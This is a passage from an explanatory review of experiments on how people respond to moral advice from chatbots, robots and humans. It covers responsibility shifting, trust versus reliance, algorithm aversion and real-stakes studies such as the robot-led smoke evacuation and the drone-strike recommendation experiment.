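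People who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to hand the choice over. To get around this, Hüholt and Szech randomly made the donation real for some participants and hypothetical for others. If people delegate to avoid responsibility, they should do it more when their choice affects a real child. With the AI they did, as 30% delegated when the donation was real and 26% when it was hypothetical. With a human, the figures were 16% and 21%, a reversal the researchers had not expected. The explanation therefore fits delegation to the AI, but something else must influence whether people delegate to a person.

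Responsibility may matter more when people have something selfish to gain. In an experiment in Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and someone else, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer if they spent extra time. About 35% did, and they gave significantly less than the others. Participants who normally cared more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so the lower giving is hard to explain by selfish people choosing the AI. People who thought the AI bore more responsibility also involved it more often.

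Someone reading about the footbridge has no money to gain and knows that nobody will die because of her answer. If she follows the advice, she must still imagine doing the pushing herself. In Wolff's study, advice significantly lowered people's sense of responsibility in easy choices, such as train or bus, but not in the life-and-death dilemmas. Shifting responsibility may well be important for someone operating a real lever, but it probably explains little of what happened in the footbridge experiment.

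### Reasons found afterwards

Hüholt and Szech also provide some of the best evidence that people adjust their opinion of a machine to suit their choice. In their first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, but only one of the 27 people who delegated to a human gave that reason. Taken at face value, these answers support the idea that people follow machines because they respect the machines' reasoning.

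But the second study suggests that people respected the AI's ability partly because doing so was convenient. They rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when they could hand it a real choice, and 2.63 when the choice was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to a human rated it at 2.47 in both cases. The AI was no better when the donation was real, so Hüholt and Szech conclude that people raised their opinion of it to justify handing over the responsibility.

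The effect is small, and participants may have given higher ratings because they assumed researchers would not let an AI spend real money without checking that it worked. To rule this out, an experiment could tell all participants that the AI would make real donations but let only half of them use it. If self-justification raised the ratings, the increase should appear only among those who could delegate.

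Landes and colleagues found another mismatch between what changed people's answers and what people said had changed them. Participants who read good reasons were more likely than those who read only a summary to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers hadn't changed significantly more. They may have credited the reasons with a change that the recommendation alone would have produced. But good reasons may have had a small effect of their own, so some of these reports could be accurate.

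Justification after the fact describes how people defend an answer they have already adopted, so something else has to explain why they adopted it.

### Machines that sound wise

People often rate a chatbot's moral explanations above those written by humans. In the second study in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), 900 people compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they rated the AI's advice on 50 dilemmas as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

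Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults pairs of answers, one by a human and one by GPT-4, about whether and why certain acts were wrong. Before learning that a machine was involved, people rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. They later identified the machine's answers more often than they would have by chance, perhaps because those answers seemed better.

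*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to this study, argues that the ratings reflect how the answers were written. It also points out that the human answers came from university undergraduates, not experts. Appiah sets a much higher standard, but his column has to entertain newspaper readers as well as advise the person who wrote in, while a chatbot's answer doesn't have to entertain anyone else.

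These studies show that people like what chatbots write, which could make a chatbot more influential when it explains itself. But they can't directly explain why people follow a recommendation with no explanation, because there is no prose to like. Aharoni's participants gave their ratings without knowing the source, so the ratings also can't reflect a belief that machines reason better. At most, people who have read many good answers from ChatGPT may trust a short one because of its reputation. Even that is doubtful, because the potted plants did little damage to the reputation of Landes's chatbot where it mattered.

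A chatbot's tone can also affect how moral it seems, but the effect depends on what is at stake. *Not warm or cold, but appropriate* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared a warm chatbot with one that sounded competent. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, when little was at stake, people generally trusted the warm chatbot more and thought it more capable of moral feeling. When the possible harm was severe, they thought the competent chatbot had more moral agency and more capacity for emotion, particularly if it recommended the utilitarian option.

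The trolley problem is an extremely severe dilemma, so a cool, professional tone might help a chatbot that recommends pulling the lever. But believing that a chatbot has moral feelings is different from following its recommendation, and the everyday dilemmas showed that an adviser's influence on people can differ greatly from their opinion of it.

### What might reduce the influence

The most studied remedy is telling people that their adviser is a machine, and it does little. In Krügel and colleagues' newer trolley experiment, naming ChatGPT as the adviser reduced the average gap only from 58 points to just under 50. A more specific warning might work better, such as telling people that the chatbot gave someone else the opposite advice that morning. But it may also fail, since people followed an algorithm even when they knew it imitated convicted criminals.

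Education is only a proposal so far. After the 2023 experiment, the researchers called for teaching people to understand AI better, as Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports. In the newer paper, they argue that people need ethical literacy as well as digital literacy. This makes sense because participants followed the moral adviser at least as readily as ChatGPT, and knowing how chatbots work would not protect anyone from bad human advice. The experiment with the useless chatbot also suggests that digital literacy may not be enough, since people who had just seen a chatbot produce nonsense still followed its next piece of advice. No study discussed here has tested whether a course in ethics makes people harder to sway.

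Asking people to answer before they see the advice is easy, and it would at least let them notice if they changed their minds. But advice still swayed Landes's participants, who had all answered beforehand, and many of Tamura's and Wolff's. It is unknown whether answering first weakens the influence, because none of these experiments randomly assigned some people to answer first and others to see the advice straight away. Comparing separate studies doesn't help much. Landes and colleagues found a larger effect when people answered first, but they had chosen dilemmas for that experiment in which advice had already proved persuasive.

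Another of the 2023 proposals, reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think*, is for chatbots to present both sides. There is some indirect evidence for this from Wolff, who showed people advice from an AI and a human at the same time. Most people followed the advice when the two agreed. When they disagreed, people went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, and did not consistently side with either adviser. Conflicting recommendations make people choose between them, although they may just choose the one that matches their first instinct.

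How a chatbot presents the two sides probably matters. In Tossell's study, nearly all the military cadets who had changed their answer changed it again when their adviser reversed its recommendation. A chatbot that argued for pushing the man and then against it might therefore leave many users with the view it argued last. An experiment could test this by varying the order of the arguments and including a group that saw both side by side.

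The most drastic proposal is that chatbots should refuse to give moral advice. A refusal prevents a chatbot from swaying the person who asked, but she may ask another one or rephrase the question until she gets an answer. Krügel and colleagues also recognize that a company could train a chatbot to spot the trolley problem, but that everyday moral questions are subtler and come in many forms. Someone who asks for help wording an email to her uncle about the laptop may get moral advice even though neither she nor the chatbot raised a moral question. Refusing would also deprive people of good advice as well as bad, and there is no evidence yet on whether people who are turned away think harder about the problem or simply guess.

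## Why do people say they distrust machines whose advice they follow?

Studies of trust and studies of advice mostly measure different things. Researchers who study trust often ask people whether a machine should make a life-and-death decision, or whether it is as ethical and sincere as a person. Someone can answer no to both and still be swayed by the machine's advice. People also trust machines only modestly less than they trust humans, so we should expect them to follow a machine's advice only modestly less often.

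The conflict between what people say about machines and what they do appears even when machines and humans give identical advice. Myers and Everett's participants trusted an AI adviser less than a human who gave the same advice word for word. Yet Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people nearly as much as an unnamed moral adviser's, and Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advice in any of four studies.

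### Who should make the decision

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies, most with about 240 people from the United States and Canada. In most of the studies, participants read about a human or a machine facing a life-and-death or similarly grave decision. They then rated whether it was appropriate for that agent to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether someone should forbid it from deciding. The table shows the average of these ratings on a five-point scale, where a higher score means a more acceptable decision-maker.

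| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| How a car reacts when lives are at risk | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to risk surgery on a child, who then dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Whether to fire a missile, which misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People preferred the human every time, even when the machine's decision turned out well, so fear of a bad outcome can't be the whole explanation. In some of the studies, participants read that the machine totally lacked compassion, which could have prejudiced them. But when Bigman and Gray repeated the missile study without that description, the preference for the human was almost as strong.

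These scores measure who people think has the right to decide, which is different from both trust and reliance. We might think a court clerk has no right to sentence a burglar and still find the clerk's opinion about the sentence sensible.

Bigman and Gray argue that people object partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. In the parole study, participants rated the machine's ability to think and plan at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for a human committee. They rated the machine's ability to feel at 1.20 and the committee's at 3.70. Adjusting for these ratings removed about 60% of the gap in acceptability, and in most of the later studies the remaining gap was not significant. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because people who already dislike the idea of a machine deciding may rate its mind lower for that reason.

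A more direct test gave a weaker result. Some participants heard the surgical computer describe its emotions in an expressive voice, while others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive version raised ratings of the computer's ability to feel from 1.14 to 1.95, but its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unsettles people, which may have cancelled out any benefit. The test may also have been too weak, since few participants seem to have believed the machine, given the rating of only 1.95. When the researchers instead varied the description of a human officer, people found him a more acceptable decision-maker if he was described as more able to feel or think.

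Making the machine an adviser seemed to help more. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose the doctor with a recommendation from the computer. Most people therefore wanted the doctor to have the computer's advice but make the final decision.

Evidence of expertise helped only when people had to choose between the doctor and the computer. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But when other participants rated either the doctor or the computer alone, a higher success rate made no significant difference. They even rated a computer with a 95% success rate slightly below a doctor with 75%, though that difference fell just short of significance (p = .067). Everyone in this version had read that doctors succeed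 75% of the time on average, so they could have worked out that the 95% computer was better, but people seem to have used the figures only when they had to choose.

### Capable, but less ethical

Trust has at least two parts, which a single rating can hide. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, measured them separately with a version of the mine-train dilemma. The repairman has to decide whether to divert the train and asks a human or robot assistant, who advises him to divert it or leave it alone. Participants rated the assistant from 0 to 7 on moral trust (how ethical and sincere it seemed) and capacity trust (how capable and reliable it seemed).

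Participants placed more moral trust in the human than in the robot (4.55 and 3.66), whatever the advice. Capacity trust depended on what the assistant recommended. The robot scored higher than the human when the advice was to divert the train (5.15 and 4.66). It scored lower when the advice was not to (3.86 and 4.19), although the evidence for that difference was inconclusive. Perhaps people expect a robot to count lives and think one that doesn't must be faulty.

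The overall average score was 4.49 for the human and 4.08 for the robot. By the researchers' standard of evidence, this difference was also inconclusive, and among assistants who advised diverting the train, the evidence favoured no difference. Reporting only the average would have hidden that the robot scored lower on morality and sometimes higher on capability.

The researchers left out the 39% of people in the robot groups who rejected the idea of blaming a robot, which made the sample somewhat unusual. The trust ratings covered only the assistant, so they can't show whether its advice changed anyone's view of the dilemma.

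In *Capable but Amoral* (2022), Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues measured trust and reliance in the same people. Their 428 participants played drone operators in a computer simulation. Some chose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone, at the risk of killing bystanders, and others chose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. Each decision offered three locations, such as an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 or a 48% chance of saving 92. Reasonable people could disagree about which to choose, because the 83% option is the most likely to succeed but saves about 28 people on average, while each of the others saves about 44.

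Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, and had 30 seconds for each decision. The two experts gave advice of the same quality. Afterwards, participants rated the AI higher than the human expert on capacity trust (5.66 versus 5.15) and lower on moral trust (4.46 versus 5.00). The table shows how many participants followed each expert's advice.

| Expert | First decision | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
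|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% | 51% | 54% | 57% | 53% |
| AI | 48% | 45% | 61% | 62% | 54% |

Tolmeijer and colleagues emphasize that people came to rely on the AI slightly more. This is true of the last two decisions, but over all four there was practically no difference. The figures for the second decision are also inconsistent. The paper reports a p-value of .454 for the 6-point gap, but a gap that size among 428 people who each made both choices can't produce a p-value above about .3. The average over all four decisions is therefore a safer guide than the trend.

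Even the average is hard to interpret, because no group made the decisions without advice. Both experts recommended sensible options, and many participants may have chosen those options regardless of the advice. Equal reliance could mean that people followed the two experts equally, or that they largely ignored both.

The moral trust scores have a different problem, because they leave out answers from participants who marked an item as not fitting the expert. On average, about 120 participants did this for each moral item when rating the AI, compared with about 45 when rating the human. They may have felt that an AI, like a calculator, isn't the kind of thing that can have integrity. Some of what looks like moral distrust of machines may therefore be a refusal to judge them in moral terms.

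### Aversion and appreciation

Researchers had found both distrust of machines and reliance on them before anyone asked ChatGPT about the trolley problem. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment even when a machine's is as good or better. Tolmeijer and colleagues summarize the 2015 findings as showing that people lose trust faster in a machine that makes mistakes than in a human expert who does. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite, algorithm appreciation. People in their experiments relied more on advice from an algorithm than from a person, for instance when forecasting a song's popularity.

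These findings are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and stop after seeing them fail. That would help explain why people follow a chatbot's advice about the footbridge. Nobody finds out that the advice was wrong, so they would keep trusting the chatbot.

*AI aversion or appreciation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It found that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. They preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations in those cases and humans by an average of 0.50 in all others. Someone who readily uses AI to forecast stock trends, for example, may not want it to diagnose skin cancer, even if it is more accurate than a doctor (MIT Sloan, 2025).

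This theory fits the experiments on moral advice reasonably well. Tolmeijer's participants, who had 30 seconds to compare probabilities, thought the AI was more capable than the human and relied on it just as much. Myers and Everett's participants rated humans above AI even at understanding right and wrong, so the theory predicts that they would prefer human moral advisers. However, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* lists no article published after 2022, so the analysis can't show how people feel now that many use chatbots every day.

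Attitudes may well have changed. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results on consumers' responses to AI and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion has shrunk over time, particularly in judgments of competence, and is smaller in more realistic studies. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a body, such as robots, whereas Qin and colleagues found appreciation more pronounced for robots than for algorithms. A robot at the lever and a chatbot on a screen may therefore provoke different amounts of distrust.

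### How much difference should trust make?

A common explanation is that people talk more harshly about machines than they act towards them. Qin and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule, because they found appreciation of AI more pronounced in attitudes than in behaviour. But "behaviour" can mean choosing an adviser or responding to advice one has already read, and these may differ greatly. Krügel and colleagues' participants did not choose their adviser. Someone who would never ask a chatbot whether to kill a man may still find its answer hard to ignore after reading it.

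People may also trust a machine less than a human without distrusting it. Myers and Everett's participants tended to rate AI advisers above the midpoint of the trust scale, which may be enough for people to follow their advice. In a study by Dillion and colleagues, people who rated the advice itself trusted GPT-4o's slightly more than a newspaper ethicist's.

A rough calculation shows how little the gap in trust should matter. Suppose trust and following are correlated at r, and people trust humans more than machines by d standard deviations. The expected difference in following is then

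r × d × s,

where s is the standard deviation of following, which for a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.5. The experiment discussed in the first section found a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following. The gap in moral trust was 0.30 standard deviations in Tolmeijer's study and about 0.62 in Starr's, which gives

0.425 × 0.30 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06 and 0.425 × 0.62 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13.

So we should expect people to follow a machine at most about 6 to 13 points less often than a human. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment with and without arguments, ChatGPT's advice had an effect about 10 points smaller than the moral adviser's. That fits the estimate, but the correlation behind the estimate comes from a different kind of task and may not reflect cause and effect, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that people can trust machines less and rely on them nearly as much, and that many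 experiments are too small to detect the difference.

People's opinion of a piece of advice may be a better predictor of whether they follow it than their opinion of machines. In Wolff's fourth study, people were more likely to revise a decision if they found the advice helpful, whether it came from an AI or a human. But some may have called the advice helpful because they had just followed it.

### Deciding, advising and comparing

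Bigman and Gray's results suggest that people object to machines making moral decisions but accept their advice. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a review of 287 results, also lists an AI's role among the things that affect whether people accept it. The machine's role probably explains why Bigman and Gray found such strong objections, but it can't explain the lower trust in Myers and Everett's or Starr's studies, where the machine only gave advice.

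Tolmeijer and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to an expert that decides than to one that advises. Some participants received a recommendation from the expert, and others received a decision they could veto. This had no significant effect on trust or reliance, though the p-value for reliance was .068. Since participants had the final say in both versions, we can't tell from the experiment how they would have reacted to a machine they couldn't overrule. In Hüholt and Szech's study, people gave up the final say over a charitable donation more often to an AI than to another person, so the objection to machines deciding isn't universal.

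Tolmeijer and colleagues prefer the explanation that people rely on machines because they think machines are capable, even though they trust them less morally. Their averages fit this explanation, but they don't report whether the participants who thought the AI most capable also followed it most. Landes and colleagues' experiment counts against the explanation, because a chatbot that had just given useless answers was about as persuasive as a good one. Capability may matter more when the task is comparing probabilities than when it is deciding whether to push a man off a bridge.

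The results also depend on whether people have to choose between the human and the machine. When Bigman and Gray made people choose between a doctor and a computer with equal success rates, 93% chose the doctor. Separate ratings of the doctor and the computer were much closer. If we picked at random one person who had rated the doctor and one who had rated the computer, the doctor would have the higher rating only about six times in ten. Making people choose can turn a slight preference into near unanimity. But it can't have created the aversion to machines, because most of Bigman and Gray's participants read about only one decision-maker, as did Myers and Everett's.

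### An experiment that could settle it

To separate these explanations, researchers could ask all participants whether they would rather have advice about the footbridge case from a human ethicist or a chatbot, and then assign the adviser at random. The most informative participants would be those who asked for the human. If the chatbot's advice influenced them as much as the human's, their distrust would affect only their choice of adviser. If it influenced them much less, distrust would protect them from the chatbot's influence, and the near-equal effects in earlier studies would need another explanation.

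The same experiment could test whether capability makes up for a lack of moral trust. Before giving the advice, the researchers would tell some participants that their adviser had scored well on a test of reasoning, and others that previous users had found it honest and considerate. If Tolmeijer and colleagues are right, the test score should make people more likely to follow the chatbot, and its reputation for honesty should have a smaller effect.

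To test whether people object to machines deciding, the researchers would tell some participants that they could not overrule the adviser's answer, and ask whether they accepted this. People who object only to machines deciding should refuse more often for the chatbot than for the human, but follow both equally when they only give advice. To test the effect of comparison, the researchers would tell a separate group about only one adviser and leave out the opening question. If the gap in trust comes from comparing the two advisers, it should be smaller in that group.

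To detect a 10-point difference between the effects of human and chatbot advice, the experiment would need about 2,500 people who had asked for a human's advice. That is roughly twice as many as took part in Krügel and colleagues' experiment on advice with and without arguments.

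## Do people still defer when the choice feels real?

In most of the experiments on moral advice, participants knew that nobody would die whatever they answered. Two research teams tried to make the danger feel real, one with a smoke-filled building and the other with simulated missile strikes. In both, people usually followed the machine, even when it had just failed or was giving random answers. But those machines gave advice about facts, and none of the experiments discussed here tested whether people follow a machine's moral advice when somebody will really get hurt.

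### Five mice and a button

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people's answers to written dilemmas match what they do when the choice seems real. They brought 192 Belgian students, one at a time, into a laboratory where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students did not know that. Another 83 students only read about the cages and said what they would do.

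In the laboratory, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of the readers said they would. The real situation seems to have made people more willing to sacrifice the one mouse, though the size of the gap is uncertain (95% interval roughly 7 to 29 points). Bostyn and colleagues note that Francis and colleagues found the same tendency using virtual reality (*Virtual Morality*, 2016).

It is less clear how many students thought the mice were in danger. Afterwards, students said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Hindsight may have raised that figure, because by then the timer had run out and nothing had happened. Most students also said they had felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the 12 who had been completely certain did not change the results.

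The paper doesn't describe randomly assigning students to the two versions, so the groups may have differed from the start. A student who froze for 20 seconds would also count as having made the deontological choice, even if they didn't object to pressing the button. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticizes the habit of classifying "do nothing" as deontological and "do something" as utilitarian.

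### Can written answers predict what people do?

The students in the laboratory had answered ten written dilemmas one or two weeks earlier. Those who had favoured sacrifice were not significantly more likely to press the real button (odds ratio 1.35, where 1 means no connection). Among the readers, answers to the same dilemmas did predict what they said they would do about the mice (odds ratio 2.14). Bostyn and colleagues concluded that answers to hypothetical dilemmas do little to predict actual behaviour.

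The data are too weak for that conclusion. The 95% interval for the real button, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the readers' 2.14. Evans and Brandt tested the difference between the two connections directly and found that it was not significant. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study was too small to settle the matter. The readers also answered the mouse question straight after the written dilemmas, so a wish to be consistent could have strengthened the connection for them.

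In another reply, Plunkett and Greene (2019) combined each student's ratings of the two options into a single score. This score predicted the real choice with borderline significance (p = .077), and their analysis did not support the claim that the two were unrelated. They also argue that researchers shouldn't treat trolley dilemmas as substitutes for real emergencies. They consider the dilemmas most useful for comparing cases, such as the switch and the footbridge, to find out which mental processes produce the different answers.

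Later experiments with real consequences found a connection between people's answers to written dilemmas and their actual choices. For *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn and colleagues put 794 people in front of three confederates, two of whom would get a real, painful electric shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. The written answers predicted these choices "moderately", according to the paper's abstract, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

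In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people in the trolley problem with other participants' $1 bonuses. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen the smaller loss were more likely to do so again with real money. Losing a dollar is far less serious than losing a life, but the result suggests that hypothetical answers have some connection to how people act.

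Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that they had run real versions of the problem before the mouse experiment. Bostyn and Roets reply that participants in those versions decided who would lose meals or money that the experiment had provided, which may feel different from causing pain. The objection applies to Dickinson's bonuses too.

### What participants did the second time

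Bostyn and colleagues gave the people in the shock experiments the same choice twice. After watching the first shocks, about a third switched, most of them because they wanted to share the pain out fairly. Others had reasons that were neither utilitarian nor deontological. One participant thought the single person was already unlucky to be sitting alone, while the other two had each other. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) had argued that ordinary moral ideas explain people's answers to these dilemmas better than utilitarianism does. The participants' reasons seem to support his argument.

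These second choices also complicate experiments that compare answers before and after advice. About half of the military cadets in Tossell's study changed their answer after hearing from their adviser, but no group answered twice without advice. In the shock experiments, a third of people changed their minds with no adviser. We can't subtract that third from the cadets' half, because the people in the shock experiments had seen somebody suffer between their two choices and the cadets had not. But an experiment on advice in a real dilemma would need a group that chose twice without advice.

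The mouse and shock experiments included no adviser, so they don't show whether Krügel and colleagues' participants would have followed ChatGPT on a real footbridge. One reason to doubt it is Bostyn's suggestion that people may answer written dilemmas partly to show others that they are good. If so, a chatbot's recommendation might work by making an answer seem more respectable, which would matter less to someone deciding whether to hurt a person in the same room.

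Doubts about hypothetical dilemmas apply less to studies in which people judge a robot at the lever. According to Bostyn and Roets's summary, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argued that few of us face such choices, but we do judge the people who face them. Participants who read about a repair robot that diverted a train and then judge it are doing roughly what newspaper readers would do after a real accident.

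### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) came much closer to testing reliance under threat. Participants first followed a guide robot in an ordinary navigation task, and half of them saw it perform badly. A few minutes later, the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke, and all 26 participants followed the robot's directions.

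In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette said the team had expected some people to trust the robot, but not all of them. Everyone followed it, but with so few participants, some people in a larger group could still refuse. For the 13 or so who had seen the robot fail, the result is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 20%. Even so, most people evidently didn't treat one bad performance as a reason to ignore the robot in an emergency.

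The newspaper's headline overstates the evidence, because the participants had no human rescuer to follow instead. They may also have assumed that an emergency robot had information about the fire that they lacked. Anyone who suspected that the smoke was part of an experiment would have seen little risk in following the robot. Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, reports that people tend to overtrust robots in evacuations, but Wagner also worked on the 2016 study, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

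### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of a drone armed with missiles. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so refusing to fire at anyone would not keep innocent people safe.

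In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. A tick on a photograph meant the building held enemies, and a tilde meant it held civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again, gave a new confidence rating and decided whether to fire.

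The robot had said it could process such images but might be wrong. In fact, it couldn't see them. It disagreed in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right, and participants weren't told during the task which answers were correct. The first experiment tested 135 students in a laboratory, and the second tested 423 American adults online.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
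| Changed their identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their identification after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed the decision about firing after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing from the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The last figure in the online column, 41%, doesn't fit the others. If 65% of first answers were correct and people changed 67.3% of their answers regardless of whether they were right, 0.65 × 0.327 + 0.35 × 0.673, or about 45%, would be correct afterwards. Holbrook and colleagues report that people were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, so the figure should be above 45%. The laboratory figures are consistent. The robot agreed with participants half of the time, and its agreement changed almost nothing, so the laboratory participants' accuracy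 fell by about 9 points over all rounds.

### Should they have noticed?

This is over-trust by the standard of the robot's record, since its advice was worthless. Whether the participants had good reason to know this is a harder question. Let p be the chance that the participant is right and r the chance that the robot is right. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in a share of rounds

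D = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r,

which we can rearrange as

1 − 2D = (1 − 2p)(1 − 2r).

If the participant and the robot disagree half of the time, the left side is zero, so either p or r must be one half, which means one of them is guessing. The laboratory participants were right 72% of the time, so the one guessing had to be the robot. But the participants didn't know their own accuracy, and their average confidence was only about 55 out of 100, so many could have concluded that they were the ones guessing.

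Twelve rounds were also too few for participants to tell that the robot was unreliable. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical laboratory participant in about 32% of rounds. At that rate, six or more disagreements in twelve rounds would still occur about one time in six. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Since they believed the robot was better at the task, it made sense to change their answers. Their mistake was having so much confidence in a robot they had never seen tested, apart from a practice round in which it agreed with them.

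### Following without being convinced

Participants who changed their answer had been less sure of it, much as in Tamura and colleagues' trolley study. In the laboratory, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed.

Laboratory participants who changed their answer became no more confident, and their average stayed at about 48. Among online participants who changed theirs, confidence rose by 4 points. When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments, although its agreement carried no more information than its disagreement. People who kept their answer when the robot disagreed lost 8 or 9 points. A worthless adviser could therefore make someone more confident in a wrong answer by happening to agree with it.

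Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to follow it. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people changed their answers at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, rather than only out of obedience. This is plausible, but participants rated the robot after the task, so some may have rated it highly because they had already followed it.

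Participants were also less likely to change an answer from "allies" to "enemies" than the other way round, though they had been told that mistakes in either direction would be deadly for civilians. So the robot had less influence when its advice would lead to killing. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people in real situations might likewise be less susceptible to bad advice to harm someone than to bad advice to hold back.

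### Does a humanlike robot have more influence?

The laboratory participants sat across from either a life-sized humanoid robot, which gestured and changed its facial expression, or a projection of the same robot on a screen. The robot's physical presence made no significant difference to how often they changed their answers or decisions. Holbrook and colleagues cite a contrasting earlier result from Bainbridge and colleagues, who found that people were more willing to follow a robot's odd suggestions, such as throwing books in the trash, when it was in the room.

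The online experiment compared the projected humanoid with a machine that had cameras but no face or body. One version of the machine reacted aloud to participants' choices, in the same words as the humanoid, while the other gave its verdicts in a text box. After a disagreement, people changed their identification in 67.9% of cases with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text box. Conversation may have raised the rate by 3 or 4 percentage points, while the humanlike body apparently didn't raise it at all.

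This suggests that a chatbot can have most of a robot's influence without a body, at least when the task is to recognize a picture. Holbrook and colleagues point out that a face might matter more when the adviser appears to understand people's feelings or intentions.

Tossell's study of cadets provides the best evidence on moral advice from a robot that people had worked beside. The robot and the human adviser influenced the cadets almost equally, but the sample was so small that the margin of error for the difference is about 26 points. One adviser could therefore have been considerably more influential. The cadets also received the moral recommendations in writing, so the experiment didn't test whether hearing them from a robot in the room would have changed the result.

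### Measuring the brain during moral advice

In *Making Moral Decisions With Artificial Agents As Advisors. An fNIRS Study*, Fabre, Mouratille and colleagues (2024) recorded people's brain activity while an AI gave them utilitarian or deontological arguments about sacrificial dilemmas. Participants also answered dilemmas alone. The method, functional near-infrared spectroscopy, shines light through the scalp to track changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface.

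The AI's arguments significantly influenced participants' choices. Deontological arguments led to slower answers than utilitarian ones and to less activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and self-control. They also made participants less utilitarian. Fabre and colleagues suggest that participants didn't want to seem more cold-blooded than a machine.

That explanation goes well beyond the measurements. The same region is active in many kinds of thinking, so a drop in activity doesn't show that someone was protecting their self-image. The arguments may simply have reminded people of a reason not to kill. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and measuring someone's brain doesn't make the choice any more real to them.

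The influence on choices is more informative, because it resembles results from other methods. Wolff also found that deontological advice influenced people while utilitarian advice had little effect, and Holbrook's participants resisted advice that favoured killing. But advice to sacrifice someone can still persuade people, as it did many of Tossell's cadets.

In *Machine and human agents in moral dilemmas*, Cassioli, Angioletti and Balconi (2024) recorded brain waves and bodily arousal in 34 people who judged the decisions of humans and machines. The participants tended to find action more acceptable from a human and inaction more acceptable from a machine. We would expect the opposite from the mine-train studies, in which people blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing. A study of 34 people is weak evidence against those much larger studies, and the physiological recordings do not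 resolve the conflict.

### Advice about facts and advice about right and wrong

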